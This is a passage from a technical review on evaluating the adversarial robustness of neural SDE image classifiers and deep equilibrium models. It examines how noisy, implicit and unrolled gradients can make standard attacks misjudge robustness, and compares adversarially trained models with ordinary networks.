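If the gradient for one pixel varies between runs with a standard deviation five times its mean, a single run gives the right sign 58% of the time, averaging ten runs gives it 74% of the time, and averaging 100 runs gives it 98% of the time. PGD's many steps also average out some of the noise, so an attack without explicit averaging can still succeed when the noise is weak. To check that an attack uses enough runs, an evaluator can increase the number until robust accuracy stops falling.

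An attacker needs to average over far more runs when the multiplicative noise is strong. In the scalar equation, the variance of the gradient of z(T), divided by its squared mean, is e^(σ²T) − 1. At σ = 0.5 and T = 1 this is 0.28, so one run gives a reasonable estimate. At σ = 2.8 it is about 2,500, and the attacker needs about that many runs just to make the standard error as small as the mean gradient. Noise strong enough to stabilise the paths therefore also makes the gradient hard for an ordinary attack to estimate.

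The attack should also average over runs the same way the classifier does. If the true class gets probability 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another, the averaged probability is 0.5 and its loss is 0.69, whereas the average of the two runs' losses is 1.20. The gradients of these two quantities can point in different directions.

### Three ways to gain accuracy under attack

Averaging over noise can make a classifier smoother, and the resulting robustness is real. Suppose a sliver of the wrong class, 0.05 wide, runs through a large region of the right class. A deterministic classifier is wrong inside the sliver. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the state across it, only about 4% of runs land there, so the averaged prediction is right. Randomised smoothing adds the noise to the input and uses this effect to prove robustness.

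Noise also makes the gradient less reliable, which raises the measured accuracy under attack only until the attacker averages gradients over several runs. Noise during training acts as regularisation, which reduces overfitting and can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Turning the noise off at test time shows how much of a gain comes from regularisation, and averaging over more runs in the attack shows how much came from a noisy gradient.

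### The experiments of Liu and colleagues

In their 115,000-parameter CIFAR-10 model, Liu and colleagues placed a neural SDE between one convolutional block and a linear classifier. They tested on clean images and on images with common photographic defects such as blur and fog. The table gives percent accuracy for the neural ODE and for a neural SDE with dropout noise. For the last column, the noise stayed on at test time and the model averaged several runs.

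| Images | Neural ODE | Noise in training only | Noise in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 81.63 | 83.60 | 84.55 |
| CIFAR-10, mild defects | 75.89 | 77.02 | 79.07 |
| CIFAR-10, severe defects | 53.02 | 53.81 | 55.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 45.19 | 47.04 | 47.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, mild defects | 23.01 | 22.85 | 23.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, severe defects | 9.88 | 9.09 | 9.44 |

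On CIFAR-10, the neural SDE leads by 2.9 points on clean images, 3.2 on mildly damaged ones and 3.0 on severely damaged ones. Because its lead stays roughly the same as the damage increases, the neural SDE seems to be a better classifier in general, with no special resistance to disturbances.

The evidence on adversarial attacks is much thinner. Under multi-step PGD, the neural SDEs kept more accuracy than the neural ODE on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a dataset of larger photographs) and Tiny-ImageNet, and dropout noise did better than multiplicative noise. Liu and colleagues give these results only as curves. Their text describes an ℓ∞ attack, but the plot's caption describes an ℓ2 limit. They do not mention averaging the gradient or say how many runs the classifier averaged. The neural SDEs' advantage could therefore come from regularisation, a noisy gradient or real smoothing.

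They also plotted how the perturbation of one CIFAR-10 image grew inside the network. It grew more slowly with dropout noise than in the neural ODE, but the perturbation came from the same kind of PGD attack. *How Does Noise Help Robustness?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a later conference version, again concludes that the neural SDE is more resistant to adversarial perturbations than the neural ODE.

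### Noise as ordinary regularisation

Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov (2020), in *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, tested the regularisation effect directly. They expected noise to train the model to give similar outputs for neighbouring trajectories, making it robust to small perturbations. They used additive noise and compared networks that differed only in the type of block, training each one five times, with and without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The table gives average accuracy in per cent on clean images.

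| Dataset | Augmentation | ResNet | Neural ODE | Neural SDE, 1 run | Neural SDE, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 90.6 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 63.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 76.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 39.5 | 36.8 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Yes | 50.4 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 50.3 |

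Without augmentation, the neural SDE with 20 runs beats the neural ODE by 2 to 4 points. With augmentation, the lead is at most half a point, which Oganesyan and colleagues call negligible. The best noise level on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.79 to 0.2 once they used augmentation. They ran no adversarial attack, so they did not test whether noise improves robustness. Their results show that regularisation alone can produce a gain in accuracy of the size that Liu and colleagues found on clean images.

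Without noise, the trained neural SDE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed within half a point of its average over 20 noisy runs. An attacker could therefore craft images on the noiseless dynamics, where one run gives the exact gradient, and test them on the noisy classifier. This attack would be less reliable on Tiny-ImageNet with augmentation, where accuracy without noise fell to 37.4%.

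### Noisy residual networks

*ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) added Gaussian noise after every residual block and averaged the outputs of several such networks. A later version by Wang, Yuan and colleagues describes the result as a special type of neural SDE.

Their argument treats the class score as a quantity carried along trajectories. Without noise, an input's score equals the score at the end of its trajectory, so two neighbouring inputs can have very different scores. Noise adds a diffusion term that spreads the score out like heat. By the Feynman–Kac formula, the smoothed score is the average output over all random paths from the input. The ensemble only approximates this average because its members have different weights, while the formula averages over paths of a single equation.

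The theory gives no usable safe radius. One theorem bounds the change in the score by C(‖δ‖/σ)^α, but the constant C is unknown and depends on the dimension. Another bounds the steepness of the score, and the noise multiplies this bound by e^(−σ²). For σ = 0.1, the value used in the adversarial training experiments, this factor is 0.99, so the noise lowers the bound by 1%.

The attack was better than Liu and colleagues' because it averaged the gradient over five independent runs. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) for adversarially trained 20-layer networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

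| Model | Clean | Iterative FGSM, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no noise | 75.11 | 46.03 | 58.73 |
| Two networks, no noise | 75.75 | 47.28 | 59.73 |
| One network, noise | 77.21 | 49.06 | 65.69 |
| Two networks, noise | 80.34 | 50.06 | 66.47 |
| Five networks, noise | 82.52 | 51.48 | 67.73 |

Noise raises accuracy under iterative FGSM by 3.0 points for a single network and 2.8 for a pair. Clean accuracy also rises, by 2.1 and 4.6 points, so regularisation probably accounts for part of the gain. The gain of about 7 points under CW is less convincing, because CW was the weaker attack on every model in the table.

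After ordinary training, the noisy ensembles of one, two and five networks kept 0%, 0.02% and 0.03% accuracy under iterative FGSM. Huang and colleagues therefore describe this line of work as limited to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues cite the near-zero scores as evidence that their gradients were not obfuscated. The scores do show that noise of this size cannot protect an ordinarily trained network, but they are weaker evidence about the adversarially trained models, whose gradients are usually smaller and may need more than five runs to estimate. Images crafted on the noiseless network left the five-network ensemble with 62.99% accuracy, well above the 51.48% under direct attack. This result is more reassuring because a direct attack with badly misleading gradients would often do worse than a transfer attack.

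### Other evidence and recent work

Evidence on other randomised defences is mixed. *Barrage of Random Transforms* alters each image at random before classification, and its developers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the attack used to support this claim relied on ineffective approximate gradients, and that exact gradients gave a stronger attack. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), which studies noise inside the network, notes that averaging could overcome such defences but finds them still competitive, depending on the strength of the noise.

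Recent papers on stochastic dynamics leave the question open. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) trains a model whose noise fades as the state approaches the equilibrium for its class. It reports that noise made the model robust to "random adversarial attacks", but these are random corruptions of the image that do not use the model's gradient. *Modeling Neural Networks with Privacy Using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the privacy of neural SDE image classifiers by attacking them to find out whether a given image was in the training data. For adversarial robustness, it cites earlier work. There appears to be no available test from 2025 or 2026 that attacks a neural SDE classifier using gradients averaged over the noise.

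## Why do standard attacks misjudge deep equilibrium models?

A DEQ returns the state its solver has reached when it stops, but standard attacks use the gradient of the exact fixed point. If the solver stops far from that point, the gradient can have the wrong sign. In the clearest case, Yang and colleagues reported a DEQ that scored 80% under PGD and 6% under the gradient-free Square attack. They also found that earlier solver states seemed more robust than the final one, mainly because standard attacks do not target them.

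### The implicit gradient

The fixed point z* depends on the layer's input x. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) gives

dz*/dx = ∂f/∂z · dz*/dx + ∂f/∂x

Moving the first term to the left gives (I − ∂f/∂z)·dz*/dx = ∂f/∂x. Solving for dz*/dx and applying the chain rule to the loss L gives the implicit gradient:

dL/dx = ∂L/∂z* · (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x

The derivatives on the right are evaluated at z*. For the earlier example f(z, x) = 0.5z + x, the inverse is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches the derivative of the fixed point z* = 2x.

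In a real model, ∂f/∂z can have more than a million rows, so a program cannot compute the inverse directly. Instead it solves for u, the product of the loss gradient and the inverse, which satisfies

u = (∂f/∂z)ᵀu + ∂L/∂z*

This is another fixed-point equation, and Bai and colleagues solved it with a second run of Broyden's method that uses only the final state. They noted that one could instead store all the iterations of a particular solver and backpropagate through them, but they preferred the implicit gradient because its memory use does not grow with the number of iterations and it works with any solver. Backpropagating through the stored iterations would give an attacker a better gradient, because those iterations are what the deployed model computes.

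### The unrolled gradient

Solving the backward equation is slow, and earlier models had needed more than 30 Broyden iterations for it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, replaced the backward solve with a few extra iterations of the layer. They start from the state the solver returned, treat it as a constant, and apply

ẑⱼ₊₁ = (1 − λ)ẑⱼ + λf(ẑⱼ, x)

k times, where the damping factor λ is between 0 and 1. Damping does not move the fixed point. Ordinary backpropagation through these k steps then gives the unrolled gradient, also known as the phantom gradient. In their experiments it made training up to about 1.7 times faster.

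If the starting state is an exact fixed point, each backward step multiplies by B = λ∂f/∂z + (1 − λ)I, and the derivative of the state becomes

λ(I + B + … + Bᵏ⁻¹)·∂f/∂x = (I − Bᵏ)(I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹·∂f/∂x

The result differs from the implicit gradient only by the factor I − Bᵏ, which approaches I as k grows if the layer is contractive. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) therefore finds no significant gap between the two methods. But the gap can be large when k is small. With λ = 0.5 and k = 5, the values Yang and colleagues used in training, the computed derivative is 1.53 instead of 2 for the layer 0.5z + x, and 2.26 instead of 10 for the more slowly converging layer 0.9z + x.

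The unrolled gradient underestimates slow directions most, so it can get the sign of a pixel's effect wrong. Suppose the pixel x enters the slow layer as x and the fast one as −2x, and the loss is the sum of the two fixed points. The loss is then 10x − 4x = 6x, so its derivative is 6, but the unrolled gradient is 2.26 − 3.05 = −0.79.

Geng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate unrolled gradient has a positive inner product with the implicit gradient. This is enough for training, where a small step against the unrolled gradient lowers the loss, but not for a PGD step that uses only the signs of the gradient. For example, if the true gradient is (1, −2, −2) and the estimate is (5, 1, 1), their inner product is 1, but a step along the signs of the estimate lowers the loss that the attack is trying to raise.

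### A solver that does not converge

The layer f(z, x) = −1.5z + x has a fixed point at 0.4x, but plain iteration moves away from it. From z = 0 with x = 1, the first eight states are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44, −4.16, 7.23 and −9.85. In general, the state after n iterations is

zₙ = x·(1 − (−1.5)ⁿ)/2.5

A model that stops after eight iterations therefore computes −9.85x, so its derivative is −9.85. The implicit formula gives 1/(1 + 1.5) = +0.4, the derivative of a fixed point that the model never reaches.

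An attacker who follows the implicit gradient to increase the output makes the same mistake as one who uses the adjoint method on a single Euler step. The attacker raises x from 1 to 1.1, but the output falls from −9.85 to −10.84.

Approximate gradients are no better here. If we also apply plain iteration to the backward equation u = −1.5u + 1 and stop after seven steps, we get +7.23. The unrolled gradient with λ = 0.5 and k = 5 is +0.40. Only backpropagation through the eight iterations gives the correct value, −9.85.

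The failure depends on the solver as well as the layer. Broyden's method and plain iteration with λ = 0.5 would both converge to 0.4x. But with thousands of dimensions and a limit of eight iterations, Broyden's method can also stop far from a fixed point.

### The DEQ that scored higher under attack

Yang and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10 with their large DEQ, which has about 10 million parameters. They trained it with PGD-AT, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and computed implicit gradients with Broyden's method. The solver ran for at most eight forward and seven backward iterations. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

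| Attack | Implicit gradient | Unrolled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.97 | 37.07 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 80.10 | 36.39 |

Accuracy on clean images was 78.24%, so PGD with the implicit gradient made the model slightly more accurate. The wrong sign in the example above likewise moved the output away from the attacker's goal. Square reduced accuracy to 5.95%, so PGD with the unrolled gradient had also missed most of the model's weakness. Running a hundred times as many PGD steps made almost no difference with either gradient.

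To check convergence, Yang and colleagues measured the relative residual ‖f(z) − z‖/‖f(z)‖. It was above 0.75 at every state the solver visited (above 1.0, according to their appendix), so applying the layer once more would have changed the state by more than three quarters of the new state's norm.

The training procedure may have made this outcome more likely. Adversarial training used images generated with the same faulty gradient, so few of them were truly adversarial for the model. Yang and colleagues then kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD with that gradient, which favours models that PGD cannot attack properly.

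They tried to make the solver converge by penalizing the size of ∂f/∂z, but raising the penalty's weight from 0.4 to 3.2 still left every relative residual above 0.6. Under the largest weight, the spectral radius of ∂f/∂z (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) rose far above 1 late in training. The spectral radius in the one-dimensional example is 1.5.

Two other changes worked. The first was using 18 forward and 20 backward iterations. The model converged, and its accuracy under PGD was almost the same with the implicit gradient (39.92%) as with the unrolled gradient (40.00%). Square was weaker than PGD, as it normally is, and left 47.20%. The second was training with the unrolled gradient, with only eight forward iterations. The residual fell to 0.04, and the model kept 42.67% accuracy under PGD with the unrolled gradient and 45.34% under Square.

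### Why intermediate states look more robust

Every state the solver visits has the same shape as the final one, so the output layer can classify any of them. Yang and colleagues classified the intermediate states and picked the one in each model that was most robust to standard PGD. The table compares it with the final state under ten-step PGD, in per cent. The first column gives the training gradient and the number of forward and backward iterations.

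| Training | Final, implicit attack | Final, unrolled attack | Intermediate, implicit attack | Intermediate, unrolled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, 8/7 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 63.95 | 53.09 |
| Implicit, 18/20 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 51.44 | 51.07 |
| Implicit, 30/30 | 41.51 | 37.12 | 65.22 | 62.74 |
| Implicit, 50/50 | 37.29 | 36.70 | 74.04 | 73.93 |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 54.01 | 51.90 |

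The intermediate state scores higher than the final state in every case except the first row under the implicit attack, where the final state's score is an artefact. With 50 forward and 50 backward iterations, the intermediate state still scores about twice as high, so better convergence does not remove the effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute the misjudgment to a mismatch between the forward and backward passes. The forward solver goes through a series of states, but the implicit gradient, which comes from a separate solve, and the unrolled gradient both start at the last one. Attacks using either gradient therefore find perturbations that change the final state, and an intermediate state can react differently to the same perturbation. An attacker limited to these gradients does not have full white-box access.

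They also suggest how early states could actually be more robust. The perturbed image enters every iteration, so its effect on the state can accumulate. With f(z, x) = 0.9z + x, a change of 0.1 in x moves the state by 0.1 after one iteration, by 0.27 after three and by 1 in the limit. However, the clean state grows in the same proportion, so stopping early does not help in this example. Measuring how much of the intermediate states' robustness is real requires attacking those states directly.

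The table also shows a gap of more than five points between the two gradients on the final state of the model trained with unrolled gradients, even though its solver nearly converged. Raising the number of backward iterations from 7 to 20 lowered the score under the implicit attack by only about one point. The gap may arise because this model also runs the extra unrolled iterations in its forward pass, so the unrolled gradient differentiates the last steps the model takes.

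### The simultaneous adjoint

The first attack gradient for intermediate states is the simultaneous adjoint, which builds up u while the forward solver is running. The idea came from the adjoint method for neural ODEs. At each iteration n, Broyden's method has a state zₙ and a matrix Bₙ, its current approximation to the inverse Jacobian of the residual. The attack starts from u₀ = 0 and adds three steps to each iteration:

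1. Insert the current uₙ and zₙ into the backward equation and compute its residual, vₙ = (∂f/∂z)ᵀuₙ + ∂L/∂z − uₙ.
2. Update uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − β·Bₙvₙ, with the forward solver's matrix Bₙ and a step size β.
3. Multiply uₙ by ∂f/∂x at zₙ to get a gradient for the image at this iteration.

For f(z, x) = 0.5z + x with x = 1 and the loss L = z, the forward states are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, u also takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the final value is the correct derivative of the fixed point. Reusing Bₙ avoids building a second approximation to the inverse. In the trained model, uₙ₊₁ always gave the strongest of these attacks on the state zₙ, as expected, since it is the first u that depends on the loss at zₙ.

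Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, had already combined the solves for z and u and updated the image in the same loop to save time. On MNIST, the joint attack took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 seconds for PGD. It was also stronger on an MNIST model trained on clean images, reducing accuracy to 65.9%, compared with 80.1% under PGD. Yang and colleagues kept the image fixed during each solve because updating all three together makes convergence harder.

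### Unrolling from an intermediate state

The second method applies the unrolled gradient earlier in the solver's run:

1. Run the forward solver to an intermediate state zₙ and treat that state as a constant.
2. Apply k damped iterations of the layer, starting from zₙ.
3. Compute the loss at the resulting state and backpropagate through the k iterations to the image.

An attack can work best when it unrolls a different state from the one the model uses to classify. Against a model that classified from its third state, the strongest attack unrolled the first state by a single undamped iteration. Yang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation has to pass through some further iterations before it does enough damage.

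With either method, an attacker can also average the gradients from all the intermediate states, which is useful if the attacker does not know which state the model uses or if the model uses several. But both methods only estimate the gradient, and neither accounts for how the image affects the solver's updates before the chosen state. Backpropagation through the stored Broyden iterations would include that effect. Yang and colleagues did not report this attack, although they note that white-box attackers can usually use more memory than the model does.

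Different gradient estimates can give quite different accuracy under attack. In one comparison, on a model that classified from an early state, accuracy was 54.90% when the attack used the simultaneous adjoint at the final iteration and 45.29% when it used adjoint Broyden, a related method from concurrent work.

### Early exit and state averaging

Yang and colleagues also used the intermediate states for defence. The early-exit defence stops the solver at the iteration whose state did best under standard PGD on held-out images, and classifies from that state. The averaging defence runs all the iterations and classifies from the average of the states. Neither defence needs more memory than the original DEQ.

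The table gives the percentage accuracy of the large model trained with unrolled gradients under ten-step PGD. "Intermediate" is the attack from an intermediate state that lowered the early-exit defence's accuracy the most.

| Attack gradient | Final state | Early exit | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.03 | 79.57 | 79.67 |
| Simultaneous adjoint, final | 49.81 | 54.90 | 51.52 |
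| Simultaneous adjoint, intermediate | 59.49 | 39.19 | 52.43 |
| Simultaneous adjoint, averaged | 54.91 | 42.76 | 49.47 |
| Unrolled, final | 42.67 | 51.90 | 49.02 |
| Unrolled, intermediate | 62.24 | 29.38 | 55.10 |
| Unrolled, averaged | 51.52 | 34.20 | 47.12 |

The lowest score in each column is the relevant measure of robustness. Early exit seems to add nine points under the standard unrolled attack, but its accuracy falls to 29.38% under the strongest attack in its column, well below the final state's 42.67%. AutoAttack with the same kind of gradient lowers it further, to 25.41%. Most of the early state's apparent extra robustness therefore came from what the attack targeted.

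The effect is larger for the model with 50 forward and 50 backward iterations. Its early state scored 73.93% under PGD with the standard unrolled gradient and 12.44% under PGD with the simultaneous adjoint from an intermediate state.

Averaging does better, with a lowest score of 47.12%, but the attacks on it could have been stronger. The intermediate attack was the one that worked best against early exit, and the averaged attack does not match the defence exactly. The defence averages the states and computes one set of class scores from the result, while the attack computes a loss at each state and averages the gradients. An attack that differentiated the loss at the averaged state would match more closely. The lowest score also comes from the single best attack over all the images. Counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, as Croce and colleagues did for SODEF, could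 lower the score further.

Without adversarial training, the DEQ had no meaningful robustness. A large DEQ trained on clean images classified 92.53% of clean images correctly, but 0% after standard ten-step PGD. The same attack also reduced the accuracy of states 2 to 7 to 0%. The first state kept 2%, but its clean accuracy was only 38.81%. Averaging the states also gave 0% accuracy under the unrolled attacks. Gurumurthy and colleagues had similarly found that PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1 reduced a small CIFAR-10 DEQ's accuracy from 78.47% to 2.38%.

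Neither the fixed point nor the solver made PGD fail on these models. Attacks using the simultaneous adjoint were less reliable, and at the final iteration they left the undefended model with 8.90% accuracy. A gradient estimate designed for DEQs can therefore be worse than the standard one, so an evaluation needs several estimates.

### A wider search for the strongest attack

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, searched more systematically. They unrolled each of the eight states for one to nine iterations, with λ at 0.5 or 1, and reported the lowest accuracy among the resulting 144 PGD attacks. For all eight models they compared, the best intermediate attack lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.7 points more than PGD on the final state did.

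A difference that large can reverse a conclusion about a defence. Two new methods were added to a DEQ trained with PGD-AT, one that adjusts the image during the solve and one that uses random intermediate states in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | PGD on the final state | Strongest intermediate attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 50.55 | 49.45 |
| PGD-AT with both methods | 54.91 | 49.22 |

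PGD on the final state shows a gain of 4.4 points. Under the strongest intermediate attack, the gain disappears.

The wider search also changed two earlier findings. The strongest attacks now started from the third to fifth states, and λ = 0.5 always worked better than λ = 1. In the 2022 experiments, AutoAttack had often been weaker than ten-step PGD, which Yang and colleagues attributed to AutoAttack overfitting to inaccurate gradients. In the newer experiments with TRADES, AutoAttack was usually stronger. This suggests that poorly chosen gradient settings partly explain the earlier results.

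*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) includes the 2022 study among the DEQ evaluations whose approximate gradients raise concerns about obfuscation. The concern still applies to the 144 attacks, because they all use the same kind of gradient estimate. The gradient-free Square attack provides some reassurance, since it left the most robust 2023 model with about 67% accuracy on 1,000 images, compared with 55.18% for the best PGD attack. That model therefore showed no sign of the failure seen in the one that scored 79.97%.

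### Would exact gradients solve the problem?

McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, define the exact gradient as that of the finite computation the model actually runs, whether or not it has reached a fixed point. Their solver keeps two states, y and z, which both start at zero and update in turn:

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)yₙ + βf(zₙ, x)

zₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)zₙ + βf(yₙ₊₁, x)

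Here β is a damping factor. The backward pass recovers the earlier states by undoing each update:

zₙ = (zₙ₊₁ − βf(yₙ₊₁, x))/(1 − β)

yₙ = (yₙ₊₁ − βf(zₙ, x))/(1 − β)

Ordinary backpropagation through the recovered states then gives the gradient without storing the whole run. For the layer −1.5z + x with β = 0.9, one step gives y = 0.9x and z = −0.315x. Reversing the step recovers the starting values of zero, and backpropagation gives the correct derivative of −0.315, whereas the implicit formula would again give +0.4.

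The gradient is exact only up to rounding error. Each backward step divides by 1 − β, so with β = 0.9 one step can magnify an error tenfold, and eight steps can magnify it a hundred million times. In 32-bit arithmetic, that would be enough to ruin the recovered states. McCallum and colleagues therefore use 64-bit arithmetic for the additions and subtractions, and found that values of β between 0.5 and 0.9 worked well.

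A reversible DEQ would remove the error from an unconverged solver. It would also remove the mismatch with intermediate states, because an attacker can start the backward pass from whichever state the model classifies. If the solver stops when it meets a tolerance, the gradient would still miss the jump in the output when the number of iterations changes, as it does with adaptive ODE solvers. Losses that saturate when the model is very confident would also remain a problem for PGD.

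An attacker can get this gradient without a reversible model. If an ordinary DEQ runs for eight iterations, storing all of them takes perhaps eight times the memory of one layer evaluation, plus memory for the solver's own updates. Reversibility matters more for adversarial training, which needs a new attack for every batch, and for models with many iterations.

There appears to be no published attack on a reversible DEQ. McCallum and colleagues report 94.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for a model with 10 million parameters. Exact gradients make a model easier to attack properly but do not make it robust. Standard PGD reduced an ordinary DEQ trained on clean images to 0% accuracy, and a reversible one trained the same way would probably do no better.

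## Does adversarial training make deep equilibrium models more robust than ordinary networks?

Adversarial training makes DEQs much more robust, but not clearly more robust than ordinary networks of the same size. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, DEQs came within about a percentage point of the ordinary networks under attack and were three to five points less accurate on clean images. They got that close only with an extra defence. A later method put a DEQ about two points ahead, but the method changes the image during classification, and the attacks used to test it probably did not account for those changes.

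### Solving for the attack and the fixed point together

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for a DEQ because every attack step requires a forward and a backward solve. With ten PGD steps and one weight update, each batch needs eleven of each. That is at most 165 iterations per batch if the solvers are limited to eight forward and seven backward iterations, or 1,100 if both limits are 50.

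Gurumurthy and colleagues reduced the cost by merging the loops. Their solver updates the state z, the backward vector u and the perturbation δ at the same time:

z ← f(z, x + δ)

u ← (∂f/∂z)ᵀu + ∂L/∂z

δ ← δ + α(∂f/∂x)ᵀu, projected back into the allowed set

When all three have settled, u also gives the gradient for the weights θ, because dL/dθ = uᵀ ∂f/∂θ. Training therefore needs no further backward solve. For example, let f(z, x) = wz + x with w = 0.5, x = 1 and the loss L = z. The fixed point is 2 and u is 2. The gradient for x is u·1 = 2, and the gradient for w is u·z = 4, which matches the derivative of the fixed point x/(1 − w) with respect to w.

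The merged problem often takes 50 to 100 iterations to solve, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary DEQ, and stopping early during adversarial training would greatly reduce robustness. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small DEQ, trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, under PGD with two ℓ2 limits.

| Training | Clean, limit 1 | PGD, limit 1 | Clean, limit 0.5 | PGD, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
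| Clean images | 78.47 | 2.38 | 78.47 | 4.54 |
| PGD | 54.91 | 37.40 | 68.48 | 51.77 |
| Merged solver | 55.54 | 37.31 | 67.79 | 51.39 |

Training with the merged solver produces models about as robust as training with PGD does. Clean accuracy falls from 78% to 55% at a perturbation limit of 1, but only to 68% at the more common limit of 0.5, so the size of the perturbation accounts for much of the drop. The experiment included no ordinary network, so it cannot show whether DEQs lose more clean accuracy than other models.

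### Keeping the fixed point

Adversarial training can also destroy the fixed point, as happened to the large DEQ of Yang and colleagues when they trained it with implicit gradients and only eight forward iterations. The training loss does not prevent this because it depends only on the state the solver returns, whether or not that state is a fixed point.

The two remedies, more iterations and the unrolled gradient, differ greatly in speed. The table shows the clean accuracy and training speed that Yang and colleagues measured for the large DEQ.

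| Training gradient | Forward/backward iterations | Clean accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8/7 | 78.24 | 28.3 |
| Implicit | 18/20 | 73.16 | 22.3 |
| Implicit | 30/30 | 81.17 | 7.6 |
| Implicit | 50/50 | 73.51 | 5.3 |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 78.03 | 35.4 |

One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 24 minutes with the unrolled gradient and 2.6 hours with 50 iterations each way. The unrolled model's final state was also the most robust of the five under PGD with the unrolled gradient. Clean accuracy rises and falls by as much as eight points as the iteration limit increases, which suggests training is unstable, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

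The spectral radius of ∂f/∂z stayed near or below 1 throughout training with the unrolled gradient. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of the unrolled gradient, described earlier by Geng and colleagues, that keeps ∂f/∂z small. This likely happens because the loss is computed after five further iterations of the layer, so training penalises a layer that moves the state away from the equilibrium during those iterations.

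Another option is to build convergence into the layer. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, redesigned the image-classification DEQ so that each application of the layer shrinks the distance between any two states. This guarantees a unique fixed point and convergence in both the forward and the backward pass. Group normalisation was an obstacle because it divides features by their standard deviation, and its Lipschitz constant can be as high as 316 at a typical setting. They replaced it with mean subtraction, capped the norms of the convolutions, and used weighted averages instead of residual additions. The model ran up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with slightly lower accuracy.

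With this guarantee, adversarial training could no longer produce a layer that has no fixed point, but eight iterations might still be too few. If each plain iteration multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.9, 43% of that distance remains after eight.

### The comparison at equal size

Yang and colleagues built two DEQs to match standard networks in parameter count. DEQ-Large has about 10 million parameters, like ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL has about 48 million, like WRN-34-10. They trained both with PGD-AT and unrolled gradients, and took the scores for the ordinary networks from earlier work by Pang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. For the DEQs, each attack column shows the lowest accuracy among six ways of estimating the gradient.

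| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| DEQ-Large, averaged states | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| DEQ-Large, final state | 78.03 | 42.67 | 37.27 |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL, averaged states | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |
| DEQ-XL, final state | 82.92 | 48.58 | 43.97 |

Both DEQs are slightly less robust than the ordinary networks they are compared with, judging each model by its lowest score because a model is only as robust as its score under the strongest attack. DEQ-Large scores 47.12% against 48.51% for ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL scores 51.70% against 52.19% for WRN-34-10. Yang and colleagues describe the DEQs as competitive or slightly better, which is true of DEQ-XL under AutoAttack, where it leads by 1.9 points.

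The gaps of 1.4 and 0.5 points are small. With 10,000 test images and a score near 50%, the standard error of each figure is about 0.5 points, and the study reports no error bars. On this evidence alone, the DEQs and the ordinary networks are about equally robust.

However, the DEQs achieve this only by classifying from the average of the solver's states. An ordinary DEQ, which classifies from its final state, scores 11.2 points below ResNet-18 under AutoAttack in the large model and 8.2 points below WRN-34-10 in the XL model. The scores for the averaged states are also less certain, because AutoAttack lowered accuracy further than PGD did for the ordinary networks and the DEQs' final states, but not for the averaged states. AutoAttack's gradients were probably poor for the averaged states, and a better attack might lower their scores.

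Some of the DEQs' shortfall, however, may come from training methods developed for other networks. Adversarially trained networks usually do best with the SGD optimiser and weight decay, but the DEQs were trained with Adam and no weight decay. When Yang and colleagues later tried a standard amount of weight decay on a DEQ, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs.

### Regulating the path to the fixed point

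The follow-up by Yang and colleagues, on explicit regulations, starts from the observation that the earlier DEQs still trailed ordinary networks. It blames adversarial training for controlling only the final state. If the solver simply applies the layer repeatedly, the gap between the clean state z and the perturbed state z̃ obeys

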